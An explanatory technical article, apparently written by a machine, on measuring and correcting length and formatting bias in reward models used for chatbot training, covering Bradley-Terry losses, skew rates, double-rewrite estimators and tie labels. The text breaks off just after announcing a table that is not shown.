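# Counterfactual data augmentation to remove length and format bias from reward models

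## Reward models and how length gets into preference labels

Counterfactual data augmentation adds training examples in which one property changes and everything else stays the same, so that a model can no longer use that property as a shortcut. Here the model is a reward model, which scores answers during a chatbot's training, and the properties are length and visual format, such as lists, headings and bold text. Reward models have often scored long or heavily formatted answers higher than their content deserved, and chatbots trained on those scores have become wordier.

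### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The label records a judgement, which may come from a paid annotator, votes on a website or another language model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such labels as ground truth because annotators work under instructions and time pressure, two reasonable people may disagree, and some annotators will reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

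A reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, r. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer, which produces the number at the end of the answer. Nobody supplies these numbers in advance. Training has to find scores that fit the comparisons, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as exp(r) gives

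P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The training loss for one pair is then

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the gap would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, and the size of the gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the predicted probability. That is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the pairs the model gets wrong change it most.

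The training loss for a reward model depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding five to both changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on differences in reward. In a logistic regression, any feature that differs between the two answers and helps predict the label can gain weight, including word count. Nothing in the loss separates the features that made the annotator choose an answer from those that merely correlated with that choice.

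### From scores to a policy

A reward model's scores can be used to train a language model, called the policy, or to select among its answers. The simpler use is selection, as in best-of-N, where the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses eight answers.

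Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy itself. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has the policy write answers, scores them, and adjusts the policy towards higher scores. The quantity it maximises is

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use in their analysis: the probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β).

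That exponential turns small biases into large ones. If the reference model is equally likely to write two equally good answers, and the longer one scores 0.2 higher, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer answer only a 55% chance of winning a comparison. But with β at 0.1, the optimal policy writes it exp(2), or about 7.4, times as often as the shorter one. Best-of-N goes further, since it always picks the higher score, however small the gap. The size of a gap matters as well as its direction, and Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can rank every pair identically and still produce different policies.

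### Why the chosen answer tends to be longer

In the datasets that researchers have checked, the longer answer wins in a modest majority of pairs. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that it won 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs in three datasets. Zhao and colleagues found 58% in a test set of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. Two different things can produce such a majority, and a third can make a reward model exaggerate it.

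Longer answers often contain more useful content. A reply that gives working code and explains why it works is longer than the code alone, and most people asking would prefer it. For this reason, Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise. Removing the whole association between length and reward would discard part of a real preference.

Annotators may also favour length itself. Zhao and colleagues describe human raters as disproportionately drawn to longer outputs, and they score their policies with a length-controlled benchmark because language models acting as judges have the same tendency. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) treats length as a confounder, a factor tied to both the answer and the label that interferes with the reward model's learning of what people actually want. If annotators favour length, even a reward model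 that could judge quality perfectly would learn from their labels to reward length. Counting how often the longer answer wins doesn't show whether annotators prefer the length itself or the extra content. Separating the two requires pairs in which only the length varies.

Reward models also have difficulty learning quality at all. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs (passes through the data) and tracked the gap between the chosen and rejected scores for every training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little about them. When they grouped the pairs by gap, they found that the longer answer was usually the chosen one in pairs the model got right by a wide margin, and usually the rejected one in pairs it got wrong by a wide margin. In both groups, then, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher. They interpret this to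 mean that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs dominates the training while the rest teaches little. Increasing the reward model's size from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters improved accuracy only slightly.

This last mechanism explains how a slight majority of longer winners becomes a strong dependence on length, rather than why chosen answers are longer. Of the three datasets, the one with the smallest majority, at 55.7%, gave the reward model with the strongest link between length and score and the lowest accuracy. If label imbalance alone determined the strength of that link, this dataset should have given the weakest one. Three datasets are a small sample, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a model that simply copies its labels.

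### When a correlation becomes a bias

A reward model can be unbiased even when longer answers win more often. Suppose the labels depend only on quality, through the Bradley-Terry formula, and the model can measure quality perfectly. Scoring by quality then minimizes expected loss. Length gets no weight, even if the better answers are much longer, because it adds nothing to the prediction once the quality of both answers is known.

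Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) appear to prove the opposite in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model, using a loss of the same form as a reward model's. In their model, a preference is a weighted sum of features, some that determine quality and some that are spurious. They show that training generically puts nonzero weight on the spurious features, even with unlimited data. Their companion post on the forum LessWrong, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, makes this claim for labels that match true quality perfectly.

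The proof assumes score gaps small enough to replace the sigmoid with a straight line, and a good deal hangs on the word "generically". With one quality feature and one length feature, their solution can be rearranged to

weight on length ∝ (average length gap) − k × (average quality gap),

where both gaps run from rejected to chosen and k is the number of extra words that go with one extra point of quality. Say k is 50 and chosen answers are better by one point on average. If they are also 50 words longer, the weight on length is zero. If they are 80 words longer, 30 words are left unexplained and the weight is positive; at 20 words longer it is negative. So the weight vanishes when quality accounts for the whole length gap. Labels that depend on quality alone bring that about in this linear setting, provided length rises with quality in a straight line. The theorem and the idealised case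 are therefore compatible, though the post's wording is too strong for this exception.

Real data will rarely meet the condition. Annotators who like length push the length gap above what quality explains. If the model measures quality with error, the noise weakens the measured relation between quality and length, which shrinks k and leaves the remaining weight on length. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help, because the optimum itself puts weight on length. Moya and colleagues tested this with a small neural network on synthetic data. On pairs in which they had reversed the spurious correlation, the post reports accuracy of about 25% with both 2,000 and 128,000 training pairs.

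Ordinary accuracy tests can miss length bias in a reward model. Shen and colleagues point out that a model relying on a shortcut may score almost perfectly on held-out pairs with the same shortcut. On Zhao and colleagues' test set, always picking the longer answer would give the right answer 58% of the time.

### Length and reward in 2023

The study by Singhal and colleagues gave strong evidence that length bias is not just a quirk of PPO. It used 7-billion-parameter models from LLaMA, an early open family from Meta, and three datasets about helpfulness. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with labels derived from upvotes. RLCD contains synthetic dialogues in which a language model follows hidden instructions to produce the better and the worse answer.

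PPO lengthened the outputs on all three datasets. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length alone, the researchers sorted outputs into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared scores within each bin. Improvement among outputs of similar length made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure may make the reward model look better than it is, because outputs there were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

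They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Policies trained with this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward model won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models simulating annotators, and the researchers acknowledge that these may favour length too. But a preference for length cannot fully explain the results, because choosing the longest of eight samples from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those outputs were longer than the length-trained policies' outputs.

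Changes to PPO, such as a heavier KL penalty or excluding long outputs from the updates, often shortened the answers but never brought them back to the starting length. The researchers therefore turned to the preference data and tried two changes relevant to augmentation. In length balancing, they discarded pairs until chosen answers were longer than rejected ones by a given amount as often as they were shorter by that amount. In random pairing, they added 25% more data, using a prompt's own rejected answer as the winner and a chosen answer to an unrelated prompt as the loser in each new pair.

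| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, standard | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, length-balanced | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy, random pairing | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| Reward–length correlation, standard | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, length-balanced | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Correlation, random pairing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Mean output tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
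| Output tokens after PPO, standard | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Output tokens after PPO, length-balanced | not reported | 148 | 82 |
| Output tokens after PPO, random pairing | 139 | 256 | 112 |

Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT, but accuracy fell almost to chance, so the model had hardly any signal other than length. On RLCD, the correlation remained nearly unchanged. Balancing succeeded on Stack, where the policy trained on the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model and won 57% of comparisons against standard PPO.

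Random pairing lowered the correlation everywhere without reducing accuracy, although the researchers had not designed it with length in mind. The preferred answer in every added pair is one that was originally rejected, and rejected answers tend to be shorter, which may account for part of the effect. On RLCD, however, the resulting policy produced longer outputs than standard PPO and won only 44% of comparisons against it, so a weaker correlation in the reward model did not guarantee shorter or better outputs.

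Length bias also depends on what people are judging. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness, the correlation between length and reward was about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the answers. This is probably because refusals are short and usually harmless.

Newer reward models do not always favour longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found that an older one favoured verbose answers while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because of efforts to remove the preference for length from their training data.

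### Counterfactual pairs

Length balancing can only select from existing pairs, in which length and content vary together. A counterfactual pair has two answers built to differ in one attribute, with the rest held as constant as possible. The question "At what temperature does water boil?" and four answers to it serve as an example.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Short | Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. Higher up it boils at a lower temperature, because the air pressure is lower. |
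| Padded | That is a good question. At sea level, the temperature at which water boils is 100 degrees Celsius. Higher up, on the other hand, the temperature at which water boils is lower than it is at sea level, and the reason for this is that the air pressure higher up is also lower. |
| Bulleted | • **At sea level:** water boils at 100 degrees Celsius. • **Higher up:** it boils at a lower temperature, because the air pressure is lower. |
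| Wrong fact | Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. Higher up it boils at a higher temperature, because the air pressure is lower. |

The short and padded answers form a content-fixed pair because they say the same thing in 23 and 53 words. The short and bulleted answers form another, in which the layout changes. The short answer and the one with the wrong fact form a length-fixed pair because both have 23 words and only the content differs. Content-fixed pairs reveal a model's reliance on length or format. One measure of this reliance is the skew rate, which is how often the padded version scores higher. With length-fixed pairs, the model can learn only from content, which matters if it came to rely on length because quality was hard to learn.

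The aim is to stop rewarding length itself while still rewarding wanted content that makes an answer longer. Padding the short answer should not raise r, but adding that the boiling point drops by roughly one degree for every 300 metres of altitude may well raise it if the person asking wants to know. Fein and colleagues have much the same aim. They want length to make no difference to the reward only when correctness is held fixed, so that wordiness alone cannot lift a wrong answer above a right one. Whether the padded answer should tie with the short one or score lower because it takes longer to read is a separate decision, and the published methods do not all make the same choice.

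## Measuring how much a reward model relies on length and format

Before adding any pairs, a developer needs to know how the reward model currently treats length and format, and what people choose when they see the same answers. The attributes themselves are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters for length, line breaks for paragraphs, double asterisks for bold text, and exclamation marks for the "Sure!" style of opening. Measuring how much the reward model's score depends on any of them is harder.

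### Why a correlation is not enough

A simple way to measure how much a reward model relies on length is to score many answers and correlate the scores with length, or to subtract the average score of the short answers from that of the long ones. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference in averages the naive estimate. It combines the effect of length with the effects of everything else that varies with length in those answers.

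Suppose a reward model gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, regardless of length. If 80 of 100 long answers are correct, but only 50 of 100 short ones, the average rewards are 0.8 and 0.5. The naive estimate of the effect of length is the difference, 0.3, even though padding an answer would not change its reward. If the long answers were more often wrong, the averages could instead hide a real bonus for length. Collecting more answers from the same source reduces the random error in the estimate but does not remove this bias.

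A regression can adjust for correctness if someone has labelled it. But tone, detail, spelling and many other things may also vary with length, and nobody can label them all. Differences between prompts can also raise the correlation between length and reward across the whole collection. For example, essay requests draw longer answers than arithmetic questions, and a reward model may score essays higher in general. These differences don't affect best-of-N selection, where every candidate answers the same prompt.

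Counterfactual pairs avoid both problems, since the two answers share a prompt and are meant to differ only in length.

### Skew rate and miscalibration rate

Take N content-fixed pairs that differ in length. For pair i, let m_i be 1 if the reward model scores the longer version higher and 0 otherwise. Let h_i be 1 if most human judges choose the longer version and 0 otherwise. Then

skew rate = (1/N) × Σ m_i

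human skew rate = (1/N) × Σ h_i

miscalibration rate = (1/N) × Σ |m_i − h_i|.

The same formulas work for format, with "bulleted" and "plain" in place of "longer" and "shorter". Here is an invented example with ten pairs, where 1 means the longer version was chosen.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
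| Human majority | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's skew rate is 60%, the human skew rate is 30% and the miscalibration rate is 50%. A repaired model that picked the longer version only in pairs 8, 9 and 10 would have a skew rate of 30%, the same as the human rate, but it would disagree with people on six pairs, one more than before. A repair can therefore match the human skew rate without teaching the model when people prefer the longer version. The miscalibration rate is always at least as large as the gap between the two skew rates, and it can be much larger.

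A reward model's skew rate should match the human rate, which need not be 50%. If people reject padded responses most of the time, a model that scores them higher half the time overrates padding.

The size of the score gap between the two versions also affects the policy, and neither rate measures it, so the average gap is worth recording too.

### People and reward models on the same pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. The queries for length, structure and jargon were one-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to strengthen the attribute, then rewrote the result to weaken it. The two rewrites formed the test pair,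 a design taken from Reber and colleagues.

Three people judged each pair, with the option of calling it a tie, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged every attribute except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed expertise. Four open reward models and three language models acting as judges then evaluated the same pairs. The reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. The language models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

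The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of cases, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models scored the version with lists higher in 89.5% of cases, but people preferred it about as often, and the models and people disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. Judged by skew rate alone, lists would look like a much worse bias than length. Skew rate alone would also hide the jargon bias, because the models' rate was close to neutral at 47.5% but people chose the jargon-heavy version only 20.9% of the time. A developer who pushed all these rates to 50% would leave the jargon bias in place and make the model penalise lists that people like.

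The language-model judges were no more reliable on length. They differed most from people on length and vagueness, so a developer who uses them in place of human judges may introduce the same bias the developer is trying to measure.

After removing ties and three-way splits, Bharadwaj and colleagues had human judgments on 89 length pairs. People chose the longer version in 30 of them, or 33.7%. The sampling error on that figure is about ten percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the 26-point gap between people and reward models.

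The individual labels are much less reliable. Agreement on length was 71.9%, on a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote counts as two-thirds, the minimum. This means only 14 of the 89 pairs had unanimous votes. Random votes between two options would be unanimous for about 22 pairs, although allowing ties makes unanimity rarer. Agreement on lists was 80.7%, which means 40 of the 95 pairs had unanimous votes. Noise in the votes probably accounts for some of the miscalibration on length, and no reward model could reduce that miscalibration to zero. The overall preference for shorter answers is more believable, because random voting would have pulled the human skew rate towards 50%.

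The pairs also differ in more than length. In a sample pair on the benefits of exercise, the longer answer adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol, in stiffer prose. People may have rejected it for the prose, and a reward model may have chosen it for the details. For the list pairs, the appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, some of the "plain" versions may have kept their lists.

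To see whether the biases came from the training data, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one answer was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five attributes had an average correlation of −0.12 with human labels and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The researchers conclude that reward models amplify small patterns in their training data into strong preferences.

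This account fits lists better than length, since both the labels and the models favour structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the correlation between length and human preference was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where people leaned towards the shorter answer. Labels with that lean should not, on balance, teach a model to favour longer answers. Something else would have to be responsible, perhaps the small set of easy, length-biased pairs that Singhal and colleagues found dominated the training of their reward models.

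### Why one rewrite misleads and two can cancel the error

A language model told to lengthen an answer "but change nothing else" will usually make other changes too, such as correcting typos, smoothing the tone or tidying the layout. If the reward model responds to those changes, comparing the original with its rewrite would include their effect in the measured effect of length. Reber and colleagues' method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), corrects for this by comparing the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite.

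Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of two parts:

r = g(length, content) + h(side features),

where the side features are whatever the rewriter may alter by accident, such as spelling and tone. Start from a short answer, lengthen it, and then shorten the result. With the content unchanged, the three scores are

original: g(short) + h(s0)

rewrite: g(long) + h(s1)

rewrite of the rewrite: g(short) + h(s2).

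The original has side features s0, while s1 and s2 come from the rewriter. Subtracting gives

rewrite − original = [g(long) − g(short)] + [h(s1) − h(s0)]

rewrite − rewrite of the rewrite = [g(long) − g(short)] + [h(s1) − h(s2)].

If the rewriter has the same side effects on average whether it lengthens or shortens a response, h(s1) and h(s2) have the same average, so the last bracket averages to zero and only the effect of length remains. The original response's spelling and tone drop out because s0 does not appear in the second subtraction.

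In a hypothetical example, a short original scores 1.0, extra length adds 0.2, and the rewriter's style subtracts 0.3. The longer rewrite scores 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so comparing it with the original makes length appear to lower the score by 0.1, which is the wrong sign. Shortening the rewrite again removes the length bonus but keeps the rewriter's style, giving 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. The difference between the two rewrites, 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, is the true effect of length.

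This works only if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, which is doubtful for length. A rewriter told to lengthen may add facts, and one told to shorten may drop a caveat. If the side effects of lengthening lower the score by only 0.1 in the example, while those of shortening lower it by 0.3, the longer version scores 1.1 and the shortened one 0.7, so the estimate is 0.4, twice the true value. The two parts of the score must also add up without interacting. If a reward model penalizes a formal tone more in a long answer than in a short one, the tone's effect will not cancel.

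Rewriting can also damage the text a little more with each pass. In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, the shorter version had always been rewritten one more time than the longer one. Anything lost in that extra pass would make length look better than it is. Reber and colleagues start from both long and short originals. The error has opposite signs in these two groups, so it would cancel out if they were the same size. Reber and colleagues offer their proof only as evidence that imperfect rewrites can work under some conditions, and do not claim that rewrites in practice meet those conditions.

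The researchers first tested cases where the right answer is known. In one, they estimated how much starting a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score, an effect that should be close to zero. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to change the opening, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and gives an effect of −2.0, while the double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

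A second test measured the effect of length on a classifier that scores how positive a review is, used in place of a reward model. Length should not affect this score. The researchers resampled the reviews so that long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, the naive estimate rose, the single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate did not move. The second rewrite made only a small difference, much less than in the test with typos.

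The side effects of rewriting can matter more when the original answers are rough. The paper's appendix includes eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from an internet forum, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Four of the eight were originally short. When GPT-4o lengthened them, every score rose, by 0.029 on average. When GPT-4o shortened them again, the scores stayed high, on average only 0.004 below those of the longer versions. Most of the apparent reward for length in these four cases therefore came from GPT-4o tidying up the forum prose. Four answers are weak evidence, but they show how someone who compares an original with a single rewrite can mistake the effect of polish for the effect of length.

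Reber and colleagues then tested several leading reward models of the time and found that naive estimates of the length effect were much larger than double-rewrite estimates. They suggest that reported length bias may be largely an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models, OffsetBias, was developed to remove several biases, including length, from an earlier model. By the double-rewrite estimate, its improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

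This is more consistent with the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues than it seems. They also compared double rewrites, and a skew rate of 60% is only a mild preference for length. Most of the gap between reward models and people on length arises because people leaned towards shorter responses. A reward model can have a small length effect and still disagree badly with its users, so human judgements are needed alongside the scores. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost Reber and colleagues only about $60.

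### Newer models and the reversed bias

The reward models that tended to prefer longer answers in these tests came from an earlier generation. Fein and colleagues examined three models from Skywork's second series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa. One of the Skywork models led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

Their length test uses school mathematics problems because a correct answer can be made longer and still be correct. For each problem, they collected a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). They counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. A model with no length bias should do this equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

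| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Verbose correct answer beats wrong one | Change, in points | Reward–length correlation across prompts | Correlation within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
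| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.37 | −0.06 |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when it was the longer one. All four newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose. The Allen Institute model was affected most, scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one in nearly 44% of cases.

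In the table, answer length correlated positively with score across the prompts of RewardBench 2 under every model, including the four that penalised verbosity in the controlled test. The within-prompt correlations, which come from 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended instructions, are much smaller. Different prompts and a different type of correlation explain some of that gap, but there is also a gap on a single set of answers, where the average size of the correlation was 0.32 with all prompts pooled and 0.10 within prompts.

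On sampled answers to mathematics problems, the within-prompt correlation between length and score was between −0.02 and 0.03 for the four newer models, compared with 0.30 for DeBERTa, so ordinary variation in length made almost no difference to the newer models' scores. The penalty appeared when the researchers stretched a correct answer to nearly three times its length.

Some of that penalty may come from the rewriting rather than from length, because only the verbose answers were rewritten. The double rewrite is meant to remove this effect. The rewriter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a fairly small model that was told to add explanation and context, and it could have introduced mistakes. Fein and colleagues checked the concise answers for correctness but don't describe checking the verbose ones. The test also covers only mathematics, and they acknowledge that the balance between length and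 correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing. Still, a drop of 25 points is large, and it reflects correct answers losing to wrong ones.

Fein and colleagues also tried a correction that needs no retraining. They found the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates verbose from concise answers, and subtracted it before the model computed its score. When the correct answer was verbose, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the Allen Institute model and fell from 83.7% to 46.6% for DeBERTa. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on concise answers changed little. The procedure corrected opposite biases because it removes the model's sensitivity to length, whether the model favors longer or shorter answers.

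Added training pairs that always have the same winner can correct a bias in only one direction. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on pairs in which the padded answer loses, which makes sense for models that overvalue length. The same pairs would probably worsen the Allen Institute model's penalty on long correct answers. Anyone adding pairs therefore needs to measure the direction of the bias on the particular reward model, using prompts like those it will score, before deciding which answer should win.

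## Choosing which answer wins in each added pair

The label on an added pair matters as much as the rewrite. Labelling the short and padded answers about boiling water as a tie trains the model to ignore padding, while labelling the short answer as the winner trains it to penalise padding. There are four main rules for setting the label.

| Rule | Example pair | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Short and padded answers | Neither is better |
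| Padded version loses | Short and padded answers | Short answer wins |
| Original label kept | An annotated pair, rewritten so that the lengths match or swap | The original winner still wins |
| Better content wins at equal length | Short answer and the one with the wrong fact | Short answer wins |

Published methods often combine these ways of choosing the winner. Bharadwaj and colleagues keep the original winner and pad the losing answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds both ties and pairs in which the answer with better content wins.

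### A model that sees only length

The effect of each rule is easiest to see in a model that knows only which of two answers is longer. It scores the longer answer b points higher, so by the Bradley-Terry formula the longer answer wins with probability sigmoid(b). Suppose annotators chose the longer answer in 700 of 1,000 training pairs. The loss is

−700 × log sigmoid(b) − 300 × log sigmoid(−b),

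which is smallest when sigmoid(b) = 0.7. That gives b = ln(700/300) = 0.85.

A tie label counts as half a win for each answer. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists this among the standard treatments of ties, along with counting a full win for both sides and leaving ties out. Adding 1,000 ties gives each side 500 more wins, so b = ln(1200/800) = 0.41. The longer side still leads by 400 wins however many ties are added, so b never reaches zero. Reducing b to 0.1 takes about 7,000 ties.

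If the longer answer loses in every added pair, adding 400 pairs brings b to zero. Adding 1,000 overcorrects, giving b = ln(700/1300) = −0.62. The model then scores every shorter answer above every longer one and gets 700 of the original 1,000 pairs wrong.

Keeping the original labels removes the length bias only if the rewriting swaps the two answers' lengths. If all 1,000 pairs are copied with the lengths swapped, the shorter answer wins in 700 copies and the longer answer in 300. In the combined data, shorter and longer answers each win 1,000 times, so b is zero, and there is no need to calculate how many pairs to add. If the rewriting only makes the lengths equal, b stays at 0.85 because neither answer in a copy is longer. Adding pairs in which better content wins at equal length leaves b unchanged for the same reason.

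The improvement in b from 0.85 to 0.41 would not change the skew rate, because this model scores the longer version higher in every content-fixed pair at either value. It would not change best-of-N selection either, but it would greatly change a policy trained with a KL penalty. With β at 0.1 and a reference model equally likely to write both versions, the optimal policy writes the longer one about 4,800 times as often as the shorter one when b is 0.85, and 58 times as often when b is 0.41.

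### Why ties cannot overshoot

For two answers whose scores differ by d, the tie loss is

tie loss = −½ log sigmoid(d) − ½ log sigmoid(−d).

The loss for a tie has slope sigmoid(d) − ½, where d is the difference in reward between the two answers. In a content-fixed pair, d equals the bias b, so the loss is smallest at b = 0, where it is ln 2, or 0.69. The slope falls from 0.20 at b = 0.85 to 0.10 at b = 0.41, so each tie pushes b down less as the bias shrinks. If b is negative, the slope is negative too, and ties push b back up towards zero. Ties can therefore also help newer reward models that penalise length.

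When the longer answer is labeled as the loser, the loss is −log sigmoid(−b) and its slope is sigmoid(b). The slope is 0.70 at b = 0.85 and still 0.50 at b = 0, so the added pairs keep pushing b down after the bias is gone unless the rest of the data counteracts them.

All this depends on the content being equal. If the longer version also has better content, the tie loss is smallest when a length penalty exactly cancels the reward for that content.

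Srivastava and colleagues give the tie loss the same weight as the ordinary preference loss. Their combined formula has an extra minus sign in front of the tie term, so implementing it as written would push tied scores apart. They make clear in the text that they intend the gap to be near zero.

Statisticians have also extended the Bradley-Terry model to make a tie a third outcome. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) sets out two such extensions. In Davidson's, from 1970,

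P(A wins) ∝ exp(r(A)), P(B wins) ∝ exp(r(B)), P(tie) ∝ ν × exp((r(A) + r(B))/2),

where ν sets how common ties are. Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, requires the score gap to clear a threshold before either answer wins. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies both to DPO, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that modelling ties captures human preferences more accurately.

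A model that describes annotators better can still remove less bias. With 700 wins for the longer answer, 300 for the shorter and 1,000 ties, Davidson's model fits the data perfectly by raising ν and leaving b at 0.85. Rao and Kupper's model gives b = 0.56. In both models, a general tendency to tie can account for some or all of the added ties, so b shrinks less than it does under the half-win loss, which has no parameter for that tendency.

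### Adding quality to the model

A model that sees only length cannot show what happens to content. Suppose instead that

r = a × quality + b × length.

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also splits reward into a quality part and a part proportional to length. Assuming proportionality is a simplification, and Zhao and colleagues fit a curve instead.

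Let Q and L be the differences in quality and length between the chosen and rejected answers, and let p be the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. The slopes of the loss for one pair are

with respect to a: −(1 − p) × Q

with respect to b: −(1 − p) × L.

When the lengths are equal, L is zero and the pair has no direct effect on b. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) argues that repeated training on equal-length pairs gradually weakens a model's sensitivity to length. In the model used here, these pairs can do that only indirectly, by changing a.

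The indirect route is clearest when the longer answer is always the better one. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) shows that preference data cannot separate quality from an artefact perfectly correlated with it. If a is the reward model's weight on quality and b is its weight on length, the data determine only a + b, so a model that rewards quality and a model that rewards length fit equally well. Equal-length pairs determine a, and b then follows from the sum.

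In a less extreme version of the running example, suppose the longer answer has better content in 750 of the 1,000 pairs and worse content in 250, and annotators choose the better content 90% of the time regardless of length. They then choose the longer answer 675 + 25 = 700 times, as before. For simplicity, every quality gap and length gap is one unit. If the reward model has learned nothing about quality, a is 0 and b is 0.85. If a rises to 1, the best value of b falls to 0.46. At a = 2.20, which matches the 90% rate, b is zero.

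The table compares the fitted length weight in the length-only model with the weight in a model that also measures quality perfectly. Under each of the "padded version loses" and "better content wins" rules, the same kind of answer wins in every added pair.

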